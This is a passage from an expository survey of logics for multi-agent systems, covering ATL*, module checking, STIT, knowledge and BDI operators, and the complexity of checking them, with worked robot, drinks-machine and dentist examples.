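             such that π ⊨ ψ for every path π in out(s, f)
```

The other clauses are those of CTL*. In the standard definition, strategies have perfect recall.

Memory matters in ATL*. The two robots together can ensure GF in1 ∧ GF in2 by taking turns, but they have to remember who went last. With memoryless strategies, they choose the same joint action every time they are at s0, so the same robot goes in each time or neither ever does. In ATL, memory gives no advantage, because a coalition that can ensure F p, G p or p U q can also do so with a memoryless strategy. For ATL* on finite models, finite memory is always enough, so a finite controller can carry out the strategy.

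Sometimes a coalition cannot ensure ψ and the other agents cannot ensure ¬ψ. At s0, the passage stays empty for the next step if the robots make the same choice, and fills if they make different ones. Whatever robot 1 does, robot 2 may match it or not, so robot 1 can ensure neither X empty nor X ¬empty. The same is true of robot 2. When the agents take turns, either the coalition can always ensure ψ or the other agents can always ensure ¬ψ.

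### All agents, no agents, and agents that cannot see everything

If C contains every agent, their strategies together determine exactly one path. Any path can arise this way, because strategies with memory can prescribe the right action at each step, so the quantifier is equivalent to E. If C is empty, no strategies are fixed, so the outcome set contains all paths and the quantifier is equivalent to A. ATL* therefore contains all of CTL*.

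The argument for E assumes that an agent can act differently in any two states, but a real robot may be unable to tell some states apart. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, call a strategy uniform if the agent chooses the same action in all states that look the same to it. Jamroga and Murano point out that the translation of E no longer works when agents have imperfect information. For example, a robot may have to leave through two doors that need different buttons, with sensors that show the same picture in front of each. If a wrong button jams the doors for good, there is a path out, but no uniform strategy follows it.

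| State | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| a: before door 1 | b | jammed |
| b: before door 2 | jammed | outside |

At a, EF outside is true because the robot can press left and then right. But a uniform memoryless strategy has to use the same button at both doors, so the robot always ends up jammed. ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩F outside is therefore false, even though the robot is the only agent.

A robot with memory can press left first and right second. He and colleagues describe two semantics that differ on whether this counts as an ability. Under the objective semantics, the strategy has to succeed from the actual state, here a. Under the subjective semantics, it has to succeed from every state the robot considers possible, and a robot that thinks it may already be at door 2 has no safe first move. The translation of A still works in all these cases, because an empty coalition needs no strategy.

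### Computing what a coalition can ensure

A program checks ATL formulas by repeatedly computing controllable predecessors. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) defines the controllable predecessors of a set S for a coalition C as the states in which C has a joint choice that guarantees the next state is in S. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p, the program starts with the states where p is true and keeps adding controllable predecessors until nothing changes. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p, it starts with the same states and keeps removing those that are not controllable predecessors of the remaining set. This extends the marking procedure for module checking to agents that act at the same time.

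For robot 1 alone in the passage, the possible next states are:

| State | If robot 1 stays | If robot 1 moves |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (both out) | s0 or s2 | s0 or s1 |
| s1 (robot 1 in) | s1 | s0 |
| s2 (robot 2 in) | s0 or s2 | s0 or s2 |

A state is a controllable predecessor of S for robot 1 if at least one of its two cells contains only members of S.

- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F in1 starts with {s1}. Only s1 has a cell that contains nothing but s1, so the program adds no state. The formula is false at s0.
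- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬in2 starts with {s0, s1}. At s0, moving leads to s0 or s1, and at s1 either choice stays within the set. The program removes nothing, so the formula is true at s0. Robot 1 can keep robot 2 out by trying to enter whenever the passage is empty.
- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F in1 also starts with {s1}. The program adds s0, where robot 1 can move while robot 2 stays, and then s2, where robot 2 can leave. The formula is true everywhere.

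If robot 1 has right of way, moving at s0 leads only to s1, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F in1 is true at s0. ATL can therefore distinguish the two rules, which no CTL* formula can do.

An ATL* formula can include an assumption about the other agents. In another example by Alur and colleagues, a train asks a controller for permission to enter a gate, and the controller may grant, refuse or delay. The train cannot ensure on its own that it gets in. It can do so assuming that a controller asked infinitely often grants permission infinitely often, because the train can ask again after every refusal. Weak fairness is not enough, because a train that has just been refused is not asking at that moment, so its request is never permanently pending and the controller may keep refusing.

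### What checking costs

ATL model checking takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, and it is P-complete. Laroussinie and colleagues warn that this holds only if the model lists every transition. With ten robots at the passage, eleven states are reachable, but each has 1,024 joint actions, so the list has 11,264 entries. A modeller can instead describe each state's transitions by Boolean formulas about the agents' choices. ATL checking on such models is Δ₃ᵖ-complete, which is widely believed to be well above P. Even a single controllable-predecessor step then requires finding a choice that works against every reply, without a list of choices or replies to search.

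Model checking ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete. The complexity is this high because a path formula such as GF in1 ∧ GF in2 cannot be checked in steps that depend only on the current state. A model checker has to track the formula's progress along the path, using an automaton that reads the path state by state.

The automaton used to check Eψ can be nondeterministic. For FG p, for example, it can guess the moment from which p stays true, and the program searches for a path and a correct guess together. This automaton is at most exponentially larger than ψ. To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, the automaton must be deterministic, because a guess made now would have to be right whatever the other agents do later. Determinizing it can make it exponentially larger again.

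Alur and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this running time in general. They took the problem of deciding whether some system can satisfy an LTL formula for all inputs, which was known to be 2EXPTIME-hard, and reduced it to ATL* checking on a model of fixed size. The difficulty comes from the formula's length, and when that length is bounded, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

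Model checking is also less complex when strategies are memoryless. A memoryless strategy for a coalition is a list of one action per agent and state, so an algorithm can guess the list and check that every path it allows satisfies ψ. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) describes this procedure, which takes polynomial space. The paper also adds guarantees about average payoffs to ATL*, and model checking the extended logic remains 2EXPTIME-complete when strategies can use memory.

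For models that list all states and transitions, the costs are:

| Strategies | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| full information, with memory | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| full information, memoryless | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| imperfect information, memoryless | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| imperfect information, with memory | undecidable | undecidable |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that answers NP questions in one step. Undecidable means that no program can answer correctly for every model and formula. The difficulty arises when several agents who see different things have to cooperate.

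Engineers usually describe the states of a large system with variables instead of listing them all, and n yes-or-no variables can produce 2ⁿ states. He and colleagues show that with such compact descriptions, imperfect information and memoryless strategies, ATL and ATL* have the same complexity, P^NEXP. This class covers problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine for NEXP problems, whose solutions a program can guess and check in exponential time. An earlier paper had wrongly placed both logics in the lower class NEXP. A uniform strategy may have to specify actions for exponentially many situations, so writing one down can take exponential time, whatever the formula.

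### What module checking can express and ATL* cannot

Jamroga and Murano doubted that module checking was a special case of ATL* because of the complexity results. Module checking for CTL is EXPTIME-complete, while model checking for ATL is only P-complete, which would be strange if ATL were the more general framework.

They proved that the two differ with a pair of modules, which we can picture as drinks machines. The first machine sends the customer at random to one of two counters, and at either counter the customer chooses tea or coffee. The second machine has only one counter, with the same choice. Consider the formula

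```
AX EX tea ∨ AX EX ¬tea
```

With one counter, the customers must leave at least one drink possible, so one side of the "or" is always true. With two counters, they may rule out coffee at one and tea at the other, which makes both sides false. So only the one-counter machine satisfies the formula in module checking. Yet the machines satisfy the same ATL* formulas, because every counter in either machine offers the same options.

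Module checking evaluates the whole formula in a tree that omits the options the environment has rejected, whereas ATL* evaluates each nested quantifier in the complete model. In the passage, robot 1 could wait outside forever, and robot 2 could then always get in. But ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G⟨⟨2⟩⟩F in2 is false at s0, because the clause for ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ again allows robot 1 any action, including blocking the doorway.

Jamroga and Murano name two features that ATL* would need:

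- **Irrevocable strategies.** Once an agent has chosen a strategy, its other actions are gone from the model before the evaluation of the rest of the formula begins.
- **Nondeterministic strategies.** A strategy may permit several actions at the same point, as customers may leave both tea and coffee open.

Another pair of modules shows why commitment alone does not give a direct translation. In the first, the customer picks a counter, and each counter serves a single drink. In the second, everyone goes to the same counter and picks a drink there. If each customer commits to one drink, the trees look alike. If the customers leave both drinks open, AX(AX tea ∨ AX ¬tea) is true in the first module and false in the second. When strategies are both irrevocable and nondeterministic, module checking φ corresponds exactly to checking ¬⟨⟨env⟩⟩¬φ, where env is the environment. Jamroga and Murano conjecture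 that irrevocable strategies with memory cannot express all of module checking unless they can also be nondeterministic.

Alur and colleagues had already described ATL* and module checking as incomparable parts of a larger "game logic". Game logic separates the choice of a strategy from the quantifiers over the remaining paths, so it can express that robot 1 can behave so that AG EF in2 is true. Module checking, in turn, cannot express ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F⟨⟨b⟩⟩F p, which involves two agents' strategies. Strategy logic goes further by including variables for strategies, which a formula can quantify over and assign to agents. It can express that two robots follow the same strategy, or that each robot's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

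### Seeing to it that something happens

ATL* formulas can express that an agent could bring something about, but not that it is doing so. Philosophers developed logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT, to express the latter. Boudou and Lorini (2018), in *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic*, add STIT operators to CTL* and interpret them on concurrent game structures. They evaluate formulas on a path together with the joint action taken at each step. The formula stit₁ ψ, read "robot 1 sees to it that ψ", is true if ψ is true on every path that starts in the same state as the current path and with the same first action by robot 1.

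This separates the idle case at s0 from the jammed one, which the Kripke structure merges:

| What happens at s0 | stit₁ X ¬in1 | stit₂ X ¬in1 |
|---|---|---|
| both stay out | true | false |
| both try to enter | false | true |

In the idle case, robot 1 is outside by choice and would have got in if it had moved. In the jammed case, robot 2's attempt keeps robot 1 out whatever robot 1 does. ATL* cannot express this difference, since its formulas refer only to states and to what coalitions can ensure from them. Because of the extra expressive power, no program can decide in general whether a formula with operators for groups is true in some model, though Boudou and Lorini prove that the problem is decidable if the operators refer only to single agents.

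Broersen (2010), in *CTL.STIT*, applies the idea to whole strategies. He evaluates formulas at a state together with a course of events and the strategy that each agent is currently following. ATL's ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ then splits into "it is possible that" and "C is carrying out a strategy that ensures X φ". One of his reasons is that requirements on the parts of a system often depend on what the other parts are doing, for example when two agents can agree only if a third keeps a communication channel open. Another is that norms depend on current conduct, as with the rule that people must carry a licence while driving, but not merely because they are able to drive.

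In the passage, with sstit₂ for "robot 2 is following a strategy that ensures", we can write:

```
sstit₂ G ¬in2 → ¬ sstit₂ G ¬in1
```

At s0, if robot 2 is keeping itself out of the passage, it is not also keeping robot 1 out, because robot 2 can be sure of staying out only by never trying to enter, and then robot 1 can walk in. Writing the second half as "it is possible that robot 1 ensures F in1" would be a mistake, because Broersen's "possible" ranges over all strategies of all agents and so drops the assumption about robot 2. Broersen only outlines a proof that his logic contains ATL, and he gives no complete set of axioms.

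Munindar Singh's work on know-how starts from the control an agent has over which future occurs. His chapter *Technical Framework* extends CTL* to describe this control. An agent may be able to choose between two sets of futures by choosing an action, but other agents and events determine which future in the set occurs. Each set resembles the outcome set of a strategy. However, the agents in a concurrent game structure all choose a new action at every step, whereas Singh's actions can overlap and differ in length. For example, moving a block may take longer than turning a knob, and longer still if somebody gets in the way.

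In Singh's framework, a condition can become true in the middle of an action. In his example, an agent hops north over the equator from just south of it. The agent is at the equator only during the hop, so Singh's operators consider the moments during an action as well as the states before and after it. ATL* has no equivalent of his operator R, which refers to the course of events that will actually occur. The framework also includes beliefs, because an agent's know-how depends on what it believes.

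### Tools for checking strategies

Programs for checking ATL have existed for over two decades, among them MOCHA and MCMAS. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, present the first checker built for full ATL*. For infinite paths, it works in three steps:

1. It translates the path formula ψ into a deterministic automaton that assigns a number, called a priority, to each of its states.
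2. It combines this automaton with the model into a game for two players. The coalition picks its actions, the other agents reply, and the priorities that recur forever determine the winner.
3. It solves this game, called a parity game. The coalition can ensure ψ at exactly the states from which it wins.

Earlier, engineers could check ATL* only indirectly, with tools for richer logics. Checking full strategy logic is non-elementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time it takes, but its fragment SL[1G] contains ATL* and has the same complexity as ATL*. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared their tool with MCMAS-SL[1G] on processes that compete for a shared resource. The formula requires each process to have a strategy that ensures it never waits forever.

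| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] (seconds, rounded) | ATL*AS (seconds, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 49 | 234 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 113 | 4,339 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 257 | 60,851 | 21.4 |

With six processes, the older tool takes almost 17 hours. The largest gap in these figures is a factor of about 2,800, somewhat less than the "four orders of magnitude" mentioned in the paper. All the models are tiny, so the comparison is weak evidence about large systems.

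The tool handles far larger models if every course of events ends after finitely many steps, because simpler automata then suffice. It checked a model of a counter with more than three million states in less than an hour and a half, while a version that stored states one by one took over 27 hours for about half a million states. Long formulas remained a problem even with a model of only about a thousand states. The time grew exponentially once a formula combined twelve or more goals, and from nineteen goals on, every program for building the automaton ran out of resources. The complexity results predict this, since the difficulty comes from the formula.

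Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers whose two defenders share a budget. They computed the smallest budget with which the defenders can ensure that the attacker does not end up in control, which ranged from 10 to 14 units depending on the defenders' rule for judging a server suspicious. ATL* does not model the fact that real defenders see only part of what the attacker does. The tool approximates this by restricting the defenders' actions according to the evidence they have found, so the budgets depend on how well these restrictions match what real defenders know.

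*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to propose strategies for NatATL, a variant of ATL that allows only strategies simple enough to write as a short list of rules. A model checker then tests each proposal and rejects it if it is wrong. If the language model finds no strategy, an ordinary ATL check determines whether any strategy exists, though a positive result does not guarantee one simple enough for NatATL. Verification took about 70 seconds for a model with six states and about 80 seconds for one with ten.

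## Adding what agents know, believe and intend

A strategy is of little use to a robot that does not know enough to tell when to apply it. CTL* has no operator for knowledge, so the usual extension adds one. The model already links each state to its possible successors, and the extension also links each state to the states that an agent cannot rule out. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true at every one of these states, so the knowledge operator quantifies over the new links much as A quantifies over paths. Operators for desire and intention are defined in the same way, using links to the situations that an agent desires or has committed itself to.

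### What the two robots know

In an interpreted system, the links for knowledge need no separate description, because each agent already has a local state. An agent cannot rule out any reachable state in which its own local state would be the same. CTL*K adds an operator Kᵢ for each agent i to the state formulas of CTL*:

```
s ⊨ Kᵢ φ   exactly when s′ ⊨ φ for every reachable state s′
           in which agent i has the same local state as in s
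```

Kong and Lomuscio call this the observational semantics. Agents have no memory beyond what their current local state contains.

In the passage example, robot 1 sees only its own position. The formula K₁ ¬in2 means that robot 1 knows robot 2 is not inside.

| State | Robot 1 sees | It cannot rule out | ¬in2 | K₁ ¬in2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (both out) | out | s0, s2 | true | false |
| s1 (robot 1 in) | in | s1 | true | true |
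| s2 (robot 2 in) | out | s0, s2 | false | false |

At s0, robot 2 is outside, but robot 1 would see the same thing if robot 2 were inside. At s1, robot 1 knows that it is alone although it has no sensor for robot 2, because the rules never lead to a state with both robots inside. If the definition ranged over all four combinations of positions instead of the three reachable ones, K₁ ¬in2 would be false at s1 too. The definition therefore assumes that robot 1 knows the rules of the whole system.

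The formula K₁ empty is false in every state, so if robot 1 were programmed to enter only when it knows the passage is empty, it would never enter. A sensor that shows robot 1 whether the passage is occupied would solve the problem. With the sensor, K₁ ¬in2 becomes true at s0, although the three states, their labels and the seven arrows stay the same. The truth of a CTL* formula depends only on these, so no CTL* formula can express what robot 1 knows.

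CTL*K also has operators for groups. A group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true at every reachable state in which each member has its present local state. At s0, neither robot knows that the passage is empty, because neither can rule out that the other is inside. But the two have distributed knowledge of it, because s0 is the only state in which both are out. If they told each other their positions by radio, each would know that the passage is empty.

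Common knowledge is a stronger condition, requiring that everyone in the group knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It holds at a state if φ is true at every state we can reach from there by following any members' links for any number of steps. At s1, both robots know that robot 2 is outside, robot 1 because it is itself inside and robot 2 because it sees its own position. But this is not common knowledge, because robot 2 cannot rule out s0, where robot 1 could not rule out s2. K₂ K₁ ¬in2 is therefore false at s1. The links connect all three states, so the robots have common knowledge only of what is true at all of them, such as ¬(in1 ∧ in2).

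### Knowledge and time in one formula

Because Kᵢ φ is a state formula, it can appear wherever a basic fact can. In the passage example, AG(in1 → K₁ ¬in2) is true, which means that whenever robot 1 is inside, it knows that it is alone. Kong and Lomuscio also consider how private knowledge becomes common knowledge when agents cooperate. Writing C for common knowledge in the group, they express "on some path, if agent 1 at some point knows p, p later becomes common knowledge" as EF(K₁ p → F C p). This formula is too weak because it is true if there is any reachable state where agent 1 does not know p. A better version is E(F K₁ p ∧ G(K₁ p → F C p)), which requires agent 1 to know p at some point on the path.

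With the controller's knowledge included, their requirement for each train in the shared tunnel is:

```
AFG(broken → (K_C broken ∧ EX ¬tunnel))
```

K_C broken means that the controller knows the train has broken down, so this part of the formula concerns the controller's design. If the controller's local state is the same whether or not the train has broken down, K_C broken is never true, however well the rest of the system works. Because of the F at the front, the controller may still miss faults for a finite but unbounded time.

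Neither CTLK nor LTLK, the versions of CTL and LTL with knowledge operators, can express this requirement. Suppose that every agent sees the entire global state. Then K_C broken is true exactly when broken is, and deleting every knowledge operator from a formula doesn't change its value. A CTLK or LTLK formula for the requirement would therefore become a CTL or LTL formula equivalent to AFG(broken → EX ¬tunnel), but no such formula exists.

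Adding these operators does not make checking harder in the worst case. Kong and Lomuscio proved that checking CTL*K on a model that lists all its states is PSPACE-complete, as it is for CTL*. This is because whether Kᵢ φ is true depends only on the current state, so a program can compute the states where it is true and then treat it as a new basic fact.

### Agents that remember

When robot 1 leaves the passage, the passage is empty, because robot 2 cannot enter during that step. A robot that sees only its current position does not know this, but one that also remembered its previous position could infer it.

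Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time*, define memory by comparing histories, the finite sequences of states up to the present. Under synchronous perfect recall, an agent cannot tell two histories apart if they have the same length and look the same to it at every step. To follow what such an agent knows, it is enough to keep its information set, which contains the states it still considers possible. At each step, we replace the set by all successors of its members and keep those that match what the agent now sees. For robot 1 on the path s0, s0, s1, s0, s2, this gives:

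| Step | State | Robot 1 sees | Possible without memory | Possible with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s0 | out | s0, s2 | s0 |
| 1 | s0 | out | s0, s2 | s0, s2 |
| 2 | s1 | in | s1 | s1 |
| 3 | s0 | out | s0, s2 | s0 |
| 4 | s2 | out | s0, s2 | s0, s2 |

With memory, robot 1 knows at steps 0 and 3 that the passage is empty. At step 1 the system is in the same state, s0, but robot 1 does not know that the passage is empty. Whether K₁ empty is true therefore depends on the history as well as the state, so Barrière and colleagues use the term "history formulas" instead of "state formulas".

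Robot 1 also needs a clock, which synchronous recall provides by letting it count steps. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* defines perfect recall without a clock, so an agent that has passed through the local states l, l, l′, l, l remembers only l, l′, l. After leaving the passage, such a robot remembers "out, in, out" but cannot tell whether it left one step ago or ten. Robot 2 may have entered since then, so at step 3 robot 1 would no longer know that the passage is empty.

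Memory makes checking much harder. One agent's information set can be any of exponentially many sets of states. A formula such as K₁ K₂ φ is harder still because robot 1 must consider which information sets robot 2 may have, and a set of such possibilities can be exponentially larger again. Barrière and colleagues cite algorithms that take k-fold exponential time for formulas with at most k nested knowledge operators. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) confirm that the problem is non-elementary in general, even when the temporal part is only LTL. They credit Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano with the exact complexity, which depends on the alternation depth of the knowledge operators, roughly how often nested operators switch from one agent to another. With a single agent, it is enough to track one information set per moment. Kong and Lomuscio reported in 2017 that the model checker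 MCK supported perfect recall for only one agent.

Memory matters for security because an intruder can combine what it saw at different times. Barrière and colleagues give an example with two clearance levels, each showing a user different things. After two steps the system is in one of three states, and a secret p is true only in the middle one. A user at level 1 can't tell the middle state from the one on its left, and a user at level 2 can't tell it from the one on its right. A user who stays at either level never learns p, but one who starts at level 1 and then switches to level 2 can rule out both neighbours. The logic expresses this with an operator Δ for a change in how an agent observes the system. The formula Δ¹ EF Δ² K p means that a user who starts at level 1 can reach a moment at which switching to level 2 reveals the secret.

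### Worlds that are whole trees

Knowledge operators describe an agent's information, but a specification may also concern what the agent is trying to do. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are more than strong desires. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) explains that, in his view, an intention is a plan to which an agent has committed itself. For example, someone who intends to go to Paris in spring works out the dates and trains over the following months and stops considering plans that conflict with the trip.

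Rao and Georgeff express this view in a logic of the CTL* type. Here a "world" is a whole computation tree, with its own facts at each moment, though elsewhere the word is another name for a state. An agent that is uncertain about its situation has several belief worlds, and the branches within each world are the options the agent believes it has. Rao and Georgeff compare this with a decision tree, where the arcs from a chance node correspond to different worlds and the arcs from a decision node correspond to different branches of one world.

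Three relations link the present world and moment to the agent's belief worlds, goal worlds and intention worlds, and all three may change over time. BEL φ is true if φ is true at the present moment in every belief world, and GOAL and INTEND work the same way over their own worlds. The operators "optional" and "inevitable" are CTL*'s path quantifiers E and A, so BEL(EF p) means that the agent believes p is reachable.

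A sub-world is what remains of a tree after some branches are cut off, with the facts on the remaining branches unchanged. Every belief world must have at least one goal world as a sub-world, and every goal world must have at least one intention world as a sub-world. The agent therefore selects some of the futures it believes are open, and commits itself to some of the futures it selected.

A path in a sub-world is also a path in the larger world. An agent with the goal EF p therefore also believes EF p, and an agent that intends EF p also has it as a goal. The same does not hold for A, because GOAL(AF p) implies only BEL(EF p). An agent that aims to make p inevitable has to believe that p is possible but need not believe that it will succeed.

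### Going to the dentist

A patient wants to have a tooth filled, and she believes that every filling hurts. She should not therefore count as wanting or intending pain. Let f mean that the tooth is filled and p that she is in pain. Rao and Georgeff's solution uses five worlds:

| World | Sub-world of | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|
| b1 (belief) | – | she may or may not have the filling, and every filling hurts |
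| g1 (goal) | b1 | she has the filling, and it hurts |
| g2 (goal) | no belief world | she has the filling without pain |
| i1 (intention) | g1 | she has the filling, and it hurts |
| i2 (intention) | g2 | she has the filling without pain |

BEL(AG(f → p)) is true because AG(f → p) holds in b1, her only belief world. GOAL(AF f) and INTEND(AF f) are true because she has the filling in every goal and intention world. GOAL(AF p) is false because AF p fails in g2, and INTEND(AF p) is false because AF p fails in i2.

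The example works only because every belief world must contain a goal world, while a goal world may lie outside all belief worlds, as g2 does. If every goal world had to be a sub-world of a belief world, she would be in pain in every goal world, and pain would be one of her goals. The drawback is that g2, one of the worlds that represent her goals, is a world she considers impossible. She can still use her belief when she plans, for example by taking a painkiller with her.

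Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had formalised Bratman's theory at about the same time, using linear time and goal worlds chosen from the belief worlds. In their logic, whatever an agent believes is also one of its goals, so someone who believes that the sun will rise has the sunrise as a goal. They define an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has reached the goal or can never reach it. According to Rao and Georgeff, this definition keeps an agent from intending a side effect only if the agent at some point stops believing that the side effect will follow, so a patient who always expects the pain would still intend it.

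### When to give up an intention

An agent that drops an intention at the first distraction is not committed to it, but an agent that never drops one will keep trying even when success is impossible. Rao and Georgeff describe three commitment strategies a designer can choose from. The formulas below use a weak "until", written W, which is also true if its left side stays true forever.

```
blind          INTEND(AF φ) → A(INTEND(AF φ) W BEL φ)
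single-minded  INTEND(AF φ) → A(INTEND(AF φ) W (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(EF φ)))
open-minded    INTEND(AF φ) → A(INTEND(AF φ) W (BEL φ ∨ ¬GOAL(EF φ)))
```

Suppose robot 1 intends to get into the passage, so φ is in1, and robot 2 breaks down inside. If robot 1 is blindly committed, it keeps its intention until it believes it is in the passage. If it is single-minded, it may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that it can get in. If it is open-minded, it may drop the intention as soon as getting in is no longer a goal, for instance because somebody else has made the delivery. It may also do so when it no longer believes that it can get in, because an agent that does not believe EF φ cannot have EF φ as a goal.

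Bratman also allowed an agent to drop an intention if it served another intention that the agent has given up. Meyer and colleagues illustrate a similar case with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Then another student opens the door. A single-minded student would still intend to climb, because climbing is still possible, while an open-minded one could drop the plan. Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in a mixed strategy, in which the agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. A student following this strategy would still climb the wall after the door was opened.

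The formulas only forbid dropping an intention too early. A further axiom, INTEND φ → AF ¬INTEND φ, excludes putting it off for ever. Together with blind commitment, it implies

```
INTEND(AF φ) → AF BEL φ
```

On every path, the agent either comes to believe φ or keeps the intention forever, and the new axiom excludes the second case. A blindly committed agent therefore always ends up believing that it has succeeded. If robot 2 has broken down permanently, robot 1 can satisfy both axioms only by wrongly coming to believe that it is in the passage. A designer who adopts both axioms in effect assumes that the agent never intends something that turns out to be impossible.

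For a single-minded agent, the same conclusion needs the extra premise that the agent keeps believing φ is possible until it believes φ has been achieved. Rao and Georgeff were dissatisfied with these results because the theorems hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, and because the agent cannot ensure that the extra premise is true. They proved another version for a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and does not lose its beliefs about φ as a result of its own actions. They consider this reasonable in a world without surprises. In all versions, the step from believing φ to achieving it requires the agent's beliefs to be true.

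Another axiom requires an agent to attempt any basic action it intends to perform next. Meyer and colleagues find this rather strict, since an agent might sensibly postpone the action.

Branching time also helps with the Little Nell puzzle. Nell is in mortal danger, and her rescuer intends to save her and is confident of succeeding. He concludes that she will be safe, so he drops the intention. Avoiding this result takes care in a logic with a single future. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, his intention implies only BEL(EF safe), the belief that there is a way for her to become safe. None of the three strategies lets him drop the intention because of that belief, but he may drop it once he believes that she is safe now.

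### Checking beliefs, desires and intentions

A program can check such formulas only if the worlds and the links between them have a finite description. La Torre and Parlato describe each world by a Kripke structure. Finite automata read the events so far and determine which worlds the agent can access.

One example is a household robot that can fetch beer from the refrigerator or open the front door. The doorbell may ring at any time. The robot does not know whether there is beer or whether anybody is at the door, so it has four belief worlds.

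| What has happened | Worlds the robot considers possible |
|---|---|
| nothing yet | all four |
| the bell has rung | the two with a person at the door |
| the robot has come back without beer | the two without beer |
| both | the one with a person at the door and no beer |

After opening the door, the robot is again unsure whether anybody is there. Once it believes there is no beer, it always will, because nobody restocks the refrigerator in this model. We can write this as AG(BEL ¬beer → AG BEL ¬beer).

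La Torre and Parlato give a different example of a true formula, AG(BEL beer → EF fetch), which means that whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can bring some back. In the model as they define it, however, at every moment some accessible world has no beer, so the robot never believes there is beer and the formula is trivially true.

The algorithm advances all the worlds in step. A combined state records which world the agent is in, the current state of every world, and the states of the automata for belief, desire and intention. With n worlds of up to m states each, there can be about n · mⁿ combined states for each setting of the automata, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of worlds. It grows polynomially with the length of the formula in the CTL version and exponentially in the CTL* version.

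A program needs only polynomial memory if it computes truth values as needed instead of storing the whole combination. Checking the CTL* version is PSPACE-complete, the same as for CTL* alone. Checking the CTL version is also PSPACE-complete, although CTL alone takes polynomial time. La Torre and Parlato prove this by translating Boolean formulas with quantifiers, such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ that has the same value", into checking problems. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

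The translation uses one world for each variable. At step i, every path goes one of two ways, which stand for "true" and "false", and only world i records which way the path went. The fact aᵢ marks world i, and pᵢ is true at the end of that world if the path chose "true". The formula BEL(aᵢ → pᵢ) then gives the value of xᵢ, because the other worlds satisfy aᵢ → pᵢ automatically. The example becomes

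```
AX EX (BEL(a₁ → p₁) ↔ BEL(a₂ → p₂))
```

A single belief operator is enough for the proof. The problem is hard because the worlds together can store one value for each variable, while each world stays small. La Torre and Parlato's prototype for the CTL version checked small variants of the household example in under a second each.

Their algorithm treats BEL as one more kind of step. Klaus Schild had shown in 2000 that the modal µ-calculus, a standard logic of programs, can express Rao and Georgeff's propositional logic. His translation combines each pair of a world and a moment into a single state, with one kind of arrow for time and one each for belief, desire and intention. BEL φ then means that φ is true at the end of every belief arrow from the current state. The µ-calculus has operators for single steps and a way of defining a property by repeating them. EF p, for example, is true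 in the smallest set that contains every p-state and every state with a time arrow into the set. Methods for checking and proving µ-calculus formulas therefore apply to beliefs and intentions too.

### Agents that know every consequence

If φ and φ → ψ are both true at every state that an agent considers possible, so is ψ. An agent that knows or believes the premises therefore also knows or believes the conclusion, however long the proof is, and it knows every valid formula. This problem, called logical omniscience, affects both CTL*K and BDI logic. Suppose a door displays a large number, and its code is the number's prime factors. A robot that can see the number considers possible only states with that number, and hence the same code. The formula "the robot knows the code" is then true, even if calculating the factors would take centuries.

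For knowledge, one reply to the omniscience problem is that Kᵢ φ describes the information in agent i's local state, not the agent's reasoning. On this reading, if K_C broken is false, no program that uses only the controller's local state can reliably react to the fault. If it is true, the information is there, but an engineer still has to check that the controller uses it. For secrecy, omniscience is a cautious assumption, because if AG ¬Kᵢ p holds, even a perfect reasoner never learns p from what it observes.

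This reply is less convincing for beliefs and intentions, which are supposed to describe how an agent deliberates. Rao and Georgeff admit that their logic has the problem and mention that replacing the links between worlds with a weaker structure would reduce it. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) does this for part of BPICTL, a logic that adds belief, preference and intention to CTL rather than CTL*.

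In BPICTL, each state has a list of sets of states for each agent's intentions. The agent intends φ if the set of all states where φ is true is on the list. Larger sets need not be on it, so an agent can intend φ without intending what follows from φ. Preference works in a similar way, though with more conditions, and an agent desires φ if it prefers φ and believes φ to be false. An intention has to satisfy

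```
I φ → (P φ ∧ B ¬φ ∧ B EF φ)
```

If an agent intends something to be true, it prefers it to be true, believes that it is not yet true and believes that it can become true. Cao proves that the axioms are complete, meaning that they can derive every valid formula, and that a program can decide which formulas are valid. He also gives a model-checking algorithm, but no bound on its complexity.

BPICTL solves only part of the problem. Belief still has ordinary links, so agents still believe all consequences of their beliefs. The side-effect problem returns in one case, because an agent that intends φ must also intend anything it believes equivalent to φ. If the dentist's patient believes that she will be in pain exactly when she has the filling, she has to intend the pain. In Rao and Georgeff's logic she does not, because the filling is painless in one of her intention worlds.

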